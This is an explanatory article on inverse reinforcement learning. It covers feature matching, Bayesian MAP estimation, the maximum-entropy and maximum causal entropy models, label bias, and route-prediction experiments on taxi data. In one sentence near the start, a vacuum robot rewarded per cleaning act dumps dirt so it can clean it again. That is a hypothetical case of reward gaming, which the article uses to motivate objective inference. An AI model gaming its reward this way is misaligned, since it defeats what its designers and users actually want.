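# Inferring an agent's objective from demonstrations: maximum-entropy likelihoods and maximum a posteriori search in inverse reinforcement learning

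## What does it mean to infer an objective from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each situation, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the task is to infer the reward function from the behaviour. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*.

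Much of the interest in inferring objectives from behaviour comes from how hard reward functions are to write. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off a safe following distance, the distance to the kerb and to pedestrians, a reasonable speed and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. A reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify those weights. In practice, they reported, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

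This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, because a hand-written objective covers only what its author thought of. A vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, add that combining rewards for several sub-tasks is largely guesswork, because the resulting behaviour can change wildly with the rewards' relative scales. People's behaviour provides limited evidence about what they forgot to write down.

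### A small world with lava and water

The same 2017 paper introduced a gridworld that illustrates the basic terms. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the agent stands on one tile of an 8×8 grid and tries to move up, down, left or right at each step. With probability 1/32, wind pushes the agent down regardless of the move it tried. Red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water, brown tiles are for drying off and yellow tiles are for recharging. The agent's task is to reach a yellow tile without ever touching red and, if it has stepped in water, to visit a brown tile before it recharges. An observer knows the grid and the wind but not the task.

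The *state* is the agent's current tile, and an *action* is an attempted move. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next: in open space, trying to go left succeeds with probability 31/32 and ends one tile down with probability 1/32. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. A *trajectory* ξ is a sequence of states and actions, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory recorded from the agent whose objective the observer wants to know. From a fixed starting tile, a policy produces a given trajectory with probability

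$$P(\xi \mid \pi) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

For example, an agent that always tries to go left makes two moves without slipping and then slips on the third with probability 31/32 × 31/32 × 1/32, or about 0.029. Only the policy's factors depend on the agent's objective, because the wind is the same for every task.

A *reward function* r(s) gives each state a number, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. Many papers discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1. The states, actions, dynamics and reward together form a Markov decision process.

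The drying rule does not fit this format well, because a reward that depends only on the current tile is the same for yellow whether the agent is wet or dry. A designer could add a "wet" flag to the state, but someone inferring an unknown objective cannot know in advance which flags that objective needs, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*. Some work therefore replaces the reward function with a *task specification*, a yes-or-no property of the whole trajectory.

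In one demonstration from the 2021 paper, the agent tries to go left, slips into water, and detours across a brown tile before heading down, even though a direct path to yellow was open. The detour is odd if the task is only "reach yellow, avoid red", but it makes sense if the agent must dry off first. *L\*LM* (2024) uses the same gridworld to test incomplete instructions, with a person who describes the task in words but forgets the drying rule, which the demonstrations imply. In its experiments, neither the words nor the demonstrations alone consistently identified the full task.

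A demonstration can reveal an agent's objective even if it fails. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia describe an agent that never completes the task "reach yellow while avoiding red" because wind blows it off course, but its attempted moves still make its intention fairly clear. This distinguishes the problem from ordinary learning by example, where a teacher labels each case as right or wrong.

### Why the demonstrations do not settle it

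If r(s) = 0 for every tile, every policy earns zero reward, so every policy is optimal. The all-zero reward is therefore consistent with any demonstration, so it can't be used to predict what the agent will do.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and found it to be large. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no decision. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with reward functions that agree on everything in the demonstrations but differ on states the demonstrator never visited. If no demonstration passes near lava, the demonstrations provide little evidence about how far the agent would detour to avoid it.

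Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that make the observed policy optimal. They preferred a reward under which that policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible. A linear programme can find such a reward efficiently, and the heuristic rules out the all-zero reward. But it is a convenience, since an agent's real objective may well make several courses of action almost equally good.

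Abbeel and Ng gave up on recovering the reward and aimed at matching the demonstrator's performance. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = θ·f(s), where f(s) might record whether a tile is lava or water and θ holds the unknown weights. For any policy, define its *feature expectations* as the expected discounted totals of the features:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

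The expected total reward is then θ·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever θ is, so the learner does not need to know θ. Near-matches are safe too. If μ(π) lies within distance ε of the demonstrator's μ_E, and θ has length at most 1, then

$$|\theta\cdot\mu(\pi) - \theta\cdot\mu_E| \le \|\theta\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Their algorithm reaches such a match in rounds:

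1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

After the last round, the learner picks one of the collected policies at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities chosen so that the mixture's feature expectations come within ε of the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also gave an upper bound on the number of demonstrations needed. For 64 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, and 95% confidence, the bound is roughly 100,000. This is a worst-case figure, but it is far more than the five demonstrations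 used in the 2017 gridworld experiment.

Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, note that with an imperfect demonstrator the margin step can return all-zero weights. This does no harm to imitation, because a zero margin means that some mixture of the collected policies already matches the demonstrator. However, all-zero weights give no information about the demonstrator's objective.

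Matching feature averages also doesn't determine the policy. Suppose the only feature counts water tiles, without discounting, and the demonstrator enters 0.5 of them per episode on average. A policy that enters one water tile in half of its episodes and none in the rest matches this average exactly. So does a policy that enters two in a quarter of its episodes and none in the rest, but it gives a different forecast for the next episode. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one policy can be optimal for many rewards, that many policies can match one set of averages, and that Abbeel and Ng had offered no way to resolve either ambiguity.

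### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Bayesian methods estimate how probable each objective is given the demonstrations, rather than only which objectives are compatible with them. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed demonstrations if a given candidate were the true objective. The *prior* is the candidate's probability before anyone looks at the demonstrations, and it often favours simpler candidates. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they sum to one across the *candidate pool*, the set of objectives under consideration. The result is the *posterior*.

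Two candidate objectives in the gridworld are the plain task, "reach yellow, avoid red", and the drying task, which adds the rule about water. Suppose the plain task has a prior of 0.9 because it is simpler. Suppose also that an agent that has just slipped into water crosses a brown tile on its way to yellow with probability 0.1 under the plain task, by accident, and 0.8 under the drying task. The slip itself has probability 1/32 under both, so it cancels.

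| | Plain task | Drying task |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of one detour | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Posterior after one detour | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Posterior after two independent detours | 0.12 | 0.88 |

*Maximum likelihood* ignores the prior and selects the drying task after a single detour. The *MAP estimate* (maximum a posteriori) is the candidate with the highest posterior probability, which after one detour is still the plain task. After a second detour, the two methods agree. They always agree when the prior is uniform, and as demonstrations accumulate, the likelihood usually outweighs any prior that gives the right candidate a nonzero probability.

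The MAP estimate also discards information. After one detour, a robot that adopts it will recharge while wet, despite a 47% chance that this breaks a rule its teacher cares about. A robot that keeps the whole posterior can work out that drying off satisfies both candidates and takes only a few steps. The case against keeping the posterior is mostly computational. Finding the MAP estimate only requires comparing products, while computing the full posterior requires summing them over the entire pool. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which keeps the posterior, had so far worked only in fairly simple environments, such as small, discrete ones.

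For a pool Φ, demonstrations X and known dynamics M, the MAP problem is

$$\varphi^* \in \arg\max_{\varphi \in \Phi} \Pr(X \mid \varphi, M)\,\Pr(\varphi).$$

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia give this formula but call it ill-posed because it does not define the likelihood, so the 0.1 and the 0.8 have to come from somewhere else. An objective defines what counts as success, but working out how often an agent with that objective would wander over a brown tile also requires a model of the agent.

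### Entropy and divergence

The models in question rest on two quantities from information theory, and a coin is enough to define both. The *entropy* of a probability distribution p measures how uncertain its outcome is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x).$$

The less certain a forecast is, the higher its entropy. A fair coin has entropy ln 2, or about 0.69. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has entropy 0.33, and one that always lands heads has entropy zero.

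The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another. For coins with heads probabilities p and q it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D between two coins is zero when the coins are identical and positive otherwise. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) warn in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that it is not symmetric. For example, D(0.9 ‖ 0.5) is 0.37, while D(0.5 ‖ 0.9) is 0.51. The divergence also measures how strongly data favour one coin over the other. If ten flips give nine heads, the data are exp(10 × 0.368), or about 40, times more probable under the 90% coin than under the fair one. If we replace "heads" with "the demonstration satisfies the task", the same formula can measure how much better than chance an agent does at a candidate task.

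Ziebart and colleagues used entropy to supply the missing likelihood. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's average features, they chose the one with the highest entropy, because any other choice builds in preferences the averages do not support. The resulting model gives every trajectory a probability for each setting of the reward weights. Gammelli and colleagues describe the method as finding a distribution over reward functions, but their derivation uses the entropy of a distribution over trajectories. A distribution over reward functions is a posterior, which requires a prior as well as a likelihood.

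Once the likelihood is defined, an algorithm must search for the best candidate. Reward weights vary continuously, so it can start from a guess and improve it in small steps. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues note that task specifications are hard to search because there are infinitely many of them, nobody knows beforehand how much history the right one depends on, and there is no gradient to show how to improve a poor candidate.

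## How does maximum entropy turn an objective into a probability for each demonstration?

If the wind in the gridworld stops, each action leads to exactly one next state, so the agent's actions determine its whole trajectory. An observer who knows only the agent's average feature counts still needs a rule for assigning probabilities to the possible trajectories.

In 1957, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the highest-entropy distribution that matches the known averages, and Ziebart and colleagues adopted this rule.

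The water tiles make a small test case. Suppose that only three trajectories are possible, which enter zero, one and two water tiles, and that the demonstrator enters 0.5 on average. All three of these distributions match that average:

| | No water | One tile | Two tiles | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tile in half of the episodes | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Two tiles in a quarter of the episodes | 0.750 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.56 |
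| Maximum entropy | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.90 |

The first two distributions each assign zero probability to a trajectory, although the average does not justify this. The maximum-entropy distribution gives every trajectory a nonzero probability, and each additional water tile multiplies that probability by 0.434.

### Why the highest entropy?

One defence of the maximum-entropy rule treats forecasting as a game. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) traces this defence to work by Topsøe in 1979. A forecaster announces a probability for every outcome, and an opponent then picks the true distribution from those that match the known averages. The forecaster's *log loss* is −ln p, where p is the probability announced for the outcome that occurs. The loss is zero if p = 1 and infinite if p = 0. The maximum-entropy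 forecast has the smallest worst-case expected log loss.

The table shows why. Under the maximum-entropy forecast, the losses on the three outcomes are 0.484, 1.318 and 2.152. They rise by 0.834 per water tile, so the expected loss depends only on the average number of tiles. The opponent cannot change that average, so the expected loss is always 0.90. Any other forecast has an expected loss above 0.90 if the opponent picks the maximum-entropy distribution, because only the true distribution minimises expected log loss. The forecast in the first row has an infinite worst-case loss, since the opponent can pick the distribution in the second row.

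Grünwald and Dawid stay neutral on whether people should maximise entropy. They note that worst-case rules have their own problems and that maximum-entropy inference can conflict with Bayesian updating. The defence also supports the rule only for predicting the next trajectory when the averages are right. It doesn't show that the numbers inside the forecast are the agent's real preferences.

### From matched averages to exponential weights

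Write f(ξ) for the feature counts of a trajectory, which are the features summed over its states, and f̃ for their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to choose a probability P(ξ) for every trajectory so as to

$$\text{maximise } -\sum_\xi P(\xi)\ln P(\xi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\xi P(\xi) f(\xi) = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\xi P(\xi) = 1.$$

The standard method is to multiply each constraint by an unknown number, a *Lagrange multiplier*, and add it to the quantity to maximise. With multipliers θ for the features and λ for the total probability, the result is

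$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_\xi P(\xi)\ln P(\xi) + \theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\xi P(\xi) f(\xi) - \tilde f\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_\xi P(\xi) - 1\Big).$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) is zero:

$$-\ln P(\xi) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\xi) + \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\xi) = e^{\lambda-1}\, e^{\theta\cdot f(\xi)}.$$

The factor with λ is the same for every trajectory, and its only job is to make the probabilities sum to one. This gives the maximum-entropy model:

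$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\xi)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\xi'} e^{\theta\cdot f(\xi')}.$$

Z is the *partition function*, a name from statistical mechanics. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so the maximum is unique.

The multipliers θ enforce the constraints, but θ·f(ξ) also has the same form as the total reward in Abbeel and Ng's setting, so Ziebart and colleagues interpret θ as the reward weights. In the water example, θ is ln 0.434, or −0.834, a penalty of 0.834 per water tile. Gleave and Toyer consider this interpretation of θ "(somewhat) justified" because the equations for the resulting policy closely resemble those for an ordinary reward-maximising agent.

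Under this model, two trajectories with equal reward have equal probability, and a trajectory with one more unit of reward is e, or about 2.7, times as probable. Doubling every reward therefore makes the agent choose the best trajectory more consistently, though it doesn't change which trajectory is best. The all-zero reward no longer explains every behavior. It makes all trajectories equally probable, so it poorly explains an agent that keeps avoiding water.

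The model works only if Z is finite. This is guaranteed if trajectories have a maximum length, but a driver on a road network can in principle circle forever. If a junction has two different loops round the block, each with a reward of −0.5, there are 2ⁿ ways to drive n laps, each with weight exp(−0.5n). Since 2 × exp(−0.5) is about 1.21, the combined weight grows with every lap and the sum diverges, even though each lap has a negative reward. The sum is finite only if the reward per lap is below −ln 2, or about −0.69.

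Ziebart and colleagues note that if the demonstrations all reach their destinations, the best-fitting weights give a finite Z. An algorithm can still have trouble finding those weights. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes learning route preferences on a network of 200 million road segments, and reports convergence failures and large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero.

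### Fitting the weights

The derivation leaves θ unknown, and maximum likelihood supplies it. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

$$\ell(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \ln Z(\theta).$$

The derivative of ln Z is the average of f(ξ) under the model, so the gradient is

$$\nabla \ell(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\xi P(\xi\mid\theta)\, f(\xi),$$

the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. It is zero exactly when the two match, which was the original constraint. Maximising entropy subject to matched averages and maximising the likelihood of the exponential model are therefore the same problem. Substituting the solution back into the Lagrangian confirms this, since what remains is ln Z(θ) − θ·f̃, the log-likelihood with its sign reversed.

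In the water example, a search might start at θ = 0, where all three trajectories are equally probable and the expected count is one tile. The demonstrator averages 0.5, so the gradient is −0.5. Adding the full gradient to θ gives θ = −0.5 and an expected count of 0.68. The next step gives θ = −0.68 and a count of 0.58, and the steps keep shrinking until θ settles at −0.834.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion study by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), describes the same adjustment for a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. If the current weights predict more interstate miles than the driver covered, the algorithm raises the cost of the interstate.

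The log-likelihood is concave in θ, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the same likelihood and gradient. However, more than one set of weights can produce the unique best distribution. For example, if every mile of road counts once under "road type" and once under "speed", adding the same amount to every road-type weight and subtracting it from every speed weight leaves all predictions unchanged.

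Fitted weights can also grow without limit. This happens if the demonstrator never enters water, because no finite penalty brings the expected count of water visits down to zero. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* deals with extreme weights by subtracting a multiple of each squared weight from the log-likelihood, which has the same effect as a prior that favours small weights.

### Summing over paths without listing them

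The gradient requires an expected feature count over all trajectories, and there are far too many to list. A road with 20 junctions in a row and two ways from each to the next has 40 segments but over a million (2²⁰) routes. The algorithm in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* avoids listing them by adding up weights one state at a time.

1. In the *backward pass*, set Z_goal = 1 and work back from the destination. The total weight of all routes from state s to the goal is the sum, over the actions available at s, of exp(reward of the action) × Z at the next state.
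2. In the *forward pass*, set Z′_start = 1 and work forwards in the same way, so that Z′ at each state is the total weight of all routes from the start to that state.
3. Combine the two. For an action a that leads from s to s′, the expected number of times the agent takes it is

$$D_a = \frac{Z'_s\; e^{r(a)}\; Z_{s'}}{Z_{\text{start}}}.$$

The numerator is the total weight of the routes that use the action, and the denominator is the total weight of all routes. The expected feature counts are the sum of each D_a multiplied by the features of its action. If the network contains loops, the passes repeat for a fixed number of rounds, which limits the length of the routes.

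### Label bias

The backward pass also yields a policy. At each state, the probability of an action is the fraction of the total weight of paths from that state that belongs to paths starting with that action, e^{r(a)} Z_{s′}/Z_s. Earlier Bayesian methods for inverse reinforcement learning used a different policy, in which the probability of an action depends on the reward of the single best route that follows it. Ziebart and colleagues call this the action-based model and compare it with the maximum-entropy model on a map with three equally good routes from A to B.

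Routes 1 and 2 share a road out of A and separate at a fork, while route 3 has its own road. Suppose that each route has a total reward of −2, with −1 before the fork and −1 after it for routes 1 and 2. The two branches after the fork have a combined weight of 2e⁻¹, so the shared road has weight e⁻¹ × 2e⁻¹ = 2e⁻², compared with e⁻² for route 3. The driver therefore takes the shared road with probability 2/3 and then picks each branch with probability 1/2.

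| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Action-based | 25% | 25% | 50% |

In the action-based model, the best continuation is worth −2 whichever way the driver leaves A, so each way has probability 1/2. Routes 1 and 2 share one of these halves. The model gives too little probability to routes through parts of the map with many branches and too much to routes with few branches. This effect is called *label bias*, a term from research on labelling sequences such as the words of a sentence.

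As a result, the action-based model may not give the best route the highest probability. If route 1 improves to −1.8, the action-based model gives it 30% and route 3 45%, while the maximum-entropy model gives route 1 38% and route 3 31%. The bias also distorts inference. Suppose real drivers use the three routes equally often, so two-thirds of them take the shared road. The action-based model can fit this only if route 3 is worse than the others by ln 2, or 0.69, when in fact all three are equally good.

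It is tempting to blame label bias on choosing one action at a time, and Ziebart and colleagues describe it as a fault of models that normalise locally. But the maximum-entropy policy also chooses one action at a time. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, show that its local probabilities multiply out to the global formula, because each Z in a numerator cancels the same Z in the next denominator:

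$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{e^{r(a_t)}\, Z_{s_{t+1}}}{Z_{s_t}} = \frac{e^{\sum_t r(a_t)}}{Z_{s_0}}.$$

The bias comes from scoring an action by its best continuation rather than by all of its continuations.

Giving every route an equal share is not always right either. *LESS is More* (2020) starts with two equally good routes, one to the left and one to the right, then adds two more that closely resemble the right-hand one. The predicted probability of going left drops from 0.5 to 0.25, although the person's real options have hardly changed. Similarly, if routes 1 and 2 on the three-route map differ only in which side of a small park they pass, most people would say that the driver has two options, and 25, 25 and 50 per cent is the more sensible forecast. Tran and colleagues note that transport researchers have long corrected their route-choice models for overlapping roads. The meaning of "no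 preference beyond the features" therefore depends on what counts as a separate trajectory.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving in 12 weeks. They treated the road network's more than 300,000 segments as states and the 900,000 possible transitions between them as actions. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips.

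The reward had 22 features: miles on each type of road, miles at each speed level, miles on roads with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The model used one set of weights for all drivers, and the destination of each trip was known. To save time and limit loops, the team fitted the model over a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of all routes.

They compared it with three alternatives. The first predicted the fastest route. The second, maximum margin planning, looks for weights that make the demonstrated route score better than the others by a clear margin. They used the third, the action-based model, both to predict its own most probable route and to supply weights for finding the highest-reward route.

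| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy scored best on every measure, and the team reports that the differences are statistically significant at the 1% level. The gain over the action-based model's own predictions is 2.6 percentage points, or about 190 of the 7,403 trips. The difference in log probability is more impressive, because it means the real route was typically e^{1.06}, or 2.9, times as probable under the maximum-entropy model.

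In the two action-based rows, switching from the most probable route to the lowest-cost one removes label bias from the prediction step but adds only 0.4 points. Most of the overall gain must therefore come from the learned weights.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used the same drivers with more features, including the time of day, traffic reports and a separate feature for each road segment. It matched 61.0% of trips at the 90% level. It also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the extra features may not explain all of the improvement. Predicting the fastest route matched 44.0%.

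Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the algorithm printed in the original 2008 paper computes only approximate feature counts, which Ziebart confirmed to them. They wrote an exact version and tested both on taxi trips in Porto, with 292,604 road segments and deterministic transitions. The exact version beat a rule that always predicts the shortest route, but the 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule. The original study may have avoided the problem by considering only reasonably good routes. The Porto result counts against the published algorithm but not against the maximum-entropy model, since the exact version fits the same model.

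Maximum entropy showed almost no advantage over the action-based model at a larger scale. The Google Maps study trained on 110 million routes and compared the two models in nine metropolitan areas. With simple linear rewards, maximum entropy predicted the exact driving route 45.21% of the time and the action-based model 45.24%. Adding a neural network and a separate reward for each road segment raised these figures to 50.07% and 49.88%. Label bias, though a flaw in principle, therefore made almost no difference to accuracy on these roads. The most accurate method, at 50.30%, was a hybrid that considers all routes for a limited number of steps and only the best route after that. The researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing many options nearby and approximating the rest.

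### Inferring a destination

All of these tests gave the model the driver's destination. Ziebart and colleagues also inferred the destination from the first part of a trip. In this version, the objective is one of a small pool of candidates, and the road weights are already known.

Suppose a driver has travelled from A to B. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{dest} \mid \xi_{A\to B}) \;\propto\; \frac{Z_{B\to\text{dest}}}{Z_{A\to\text{dest}}}\; P(\text{dest}),$$

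where Z_{B→dest} is the total weight of all routes from B to the destination. The weight of the stretch already driven is the same for every candidate, so it cancels. The fraction is large if the driver has made good progress towards the destination and small if the driver has moved away from it.

Suppose each mile has a reward of −1, the two possible destinations are 10 miles east and 10 miles west, and one direct route dominates each sum. After the driver goes 3 miles west, the fraction is e⁻⁷/e⁻¹⁰ = e³ for the western destination and e⁻¹³/e⁻¹⁰ = e⁻³ for the eastern one. The evidence favours west by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. Even if 90% of the driver's past trips went east, the posterior probability of west is 98%.

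The Pittsburgh test had five candidate destinations, with a prior based on how often the training trips ended at each. In one example, the driver headed west, which made the three eastern destinations very unlikely. The route was about equally sensible for both western destinations, so their relative probabilities depended mostly on the prior. More driving could help distinguish them only once their best routes diverged.

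*Navigate Like a Cabbie* tested a harder version of destination prediction on 1,881 trips, without a known list of possible destinations. It compared the MAP estimate with the average of all candidate locations, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After 10% of the trip, the MAP estimate was off by 11.18 km and the weighted average by 6.70 km. After 90%, the MAP estimate was slightly closer, off by 3.13 km compared with 3.32 km. Early in a trip, even the most probable destination is usually wrong, so a point in the middle of the plausible ones is a safer guess.

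## What changes when the environment is random?

The Pittsburgh model treats the road network as deterministic. In the gridworld, though, the wind is random, so a trajectory depends on both the agent's choices and chance.

### The 2008 approximation

Ziebart and colleagues already covered random dynamics in their 2008 paper. They imagined a complete list of outcomes, o, that fixes in advance where every action would lead. Given such a list, the world is deterministic and the exponential model applies, with its own partition function Z(θ, o). Averaging over the lists gives

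$$P(\xi\mid\theta)=\sum_{o\ \text{compatible with}\ \xi}P(o)\,\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\xi)}}{Z(\theta,o)}.$$

There are usually far too many lists to sum over, so the paper makes two assumptions: randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, and the partition function is the same for every list. Z then moves outside the sum, and the remaining P(o) add up to the probability of the transitions in ξ:

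$$P(\xi\mid\theta)\approx\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\xi)}}{Z(\theta)}\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Recent work still uses this form. Gammelli and colleagues teach it for stochastic environments, and *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) uses it as the likelihood of a demonstration.

### A shortcut with a 50% chance of disaster

Gleave and Toyer show what goes wrong with a small example, RiskyPath, which they simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a safe route that always earns 1, or a shortcut that earns 1 or −100 with equal probability. Without discounting, the 2008 form gives these probabilities:

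| Trajectory | Reward | Probability of its transitions | Weight | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 1 | 1 | e = 2.718 | 0.667 |
| Shortcut, good outcome | 1 | 1/2 | e/2 = 1.359 | 0.333 |
| Shortcut, bad outcome | −100 | 1/2 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

The shortcut has a probability of about 1/3, although its expected reward is −49.5, and the bad outcome has a probability near zero. No real agent can produce these probabilities, because an agent that takes the shortcut on a third of its trips meets the bad outcome on a sixth of all its trips. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) explains that, in general, the maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories may not factor into a policy multiplied by the true dynamics.

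The error comes mainly from modelling the agent as if it knew beforehand whether the shortcut would succeed, not from the two simplifying assumptions. The original sum over lists has the same problem. In lists where the shortcut succeeds, both routes earn 1 and the model splits evenly between them. In lists where it fails, the model almost always picks the safe route. The sum therefore gives the shortcut a probability of 1/4 but almost never predicts the bad outcome.

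Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the 2008 form in a different way that helps explain the result. Suppose an agent picks its route by tossing a fair coin, and a clerk keeps the record of each trip with probability proportional to e^reward. Half of the trips use the safe route. A quarter use the shortcut and succeed, and the clerk keeps these records at the same rate as those from the safe route. The remaining quarter use the shortcut and end badly, and the clerk discards almost all of their records. A third of the kept records show the shortcut. The 2008 form correctly describes these records, but not an agent that has to choose before it knows the outcome.

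A larger reward for the shortcut's good outcome makes the error worse. If that reward were 10, the 2008 form would give the shortcut a probability above 99.9%, although its expected reward would be −45. Discounting can have a similar effect. Suppose the shortcut's good outcome gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the safe route gives a reward of 1 one step later, which is worth γ after discounting. The 2008 form then gives the shortcut the higher probability whenever γ is below 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31.

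The error also distorts inference. Suppose a demonstrator takes the safe route on all of 20 recorded trips, which suggests that the bad outcome carries a large penalty. Under the 2008 form, no penalty on that outcome can raise the probability of the safe route above 2/3, so the model cannot represent an agent that consistently avoids the risk. The likelihood of the 20 trips is therefore at most (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.0003.

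### Separating the agent's choices from its luck

The maximum-entropy principle itself also needs a change. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of two parts, as Gleave and Toyer show:

$$H(\text{trajectory})=\underbrace{\sum_t H(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t)}_{\text{transition entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_t H(A_t\mid S_t)}_{\text{causal entropy}}.$$

Here H(A_t | S_t) is the average uncertainty about the next action given the current state. The transition entropy measures uncertainty about where the action leads. The agent can't change the dynamics, but it can raise the transition entropy by going where outcomes are less predictable.

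Suppose an agent chooses between a calm corridor, which leads to one tile, and a windy corridor, which leads to one of two tiles with equal probability. The tiles have the same features, so we can't infer from the data which corridor the agent prefers.

| Quantity to maximise | Probability of the windy corridor | Causal entropy | Transition entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 2/3 | 0.637 | 0.462 | 1.099 |
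| Causal entropy | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.347 | 1.040 |

Maximising the total entropy makes the agent prefer wind, although nothing in the data supports that preference. Osa and colleagues call the extra term, which comes from the environment's randomness, "bonus entropy".

This fault differs slightly from the one in RiskyPath, although the literature often describes both as a bias towards risk. The 2008 form multiplies the weight of each windy trajectory by 1/2, so it gives the windy corridor a reasonable probability of 1/2. It fails when an action's possible outcomes differ in reward.

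Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed maximising only the causal part. Their definition starts from the probability of the actions *causally conditioned* on the states:

$$P(A\,\|\,S)=\prod_t P(A_t\mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1}).$$

Each action may depend on the states and actions so far, but not on later states. An ordinary conditional probability P(A | S) conditions every action on the entire sequence of states, including states the agent had not yet reached. In the corridor example, the final tile shows which corridor the agent took, so knowing the whole sequence leaves no uncertainty about the action. The causal entropy is still 0.693, because the agent did not know the final tile when it chose.

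The maximum causal entropy model is the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's average features under the known dynamics. The 2010 paper extends the forecasting game of Grünwald and Dawid to this setting. It shows that if the forecaster must predict each action from what has happened so far, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case loss. Maximising the total entropy and then averaging over future states does not guarantee this. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) describes the general problem as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. In the gridworld, the agent is the unknown process and the wind is the known one.

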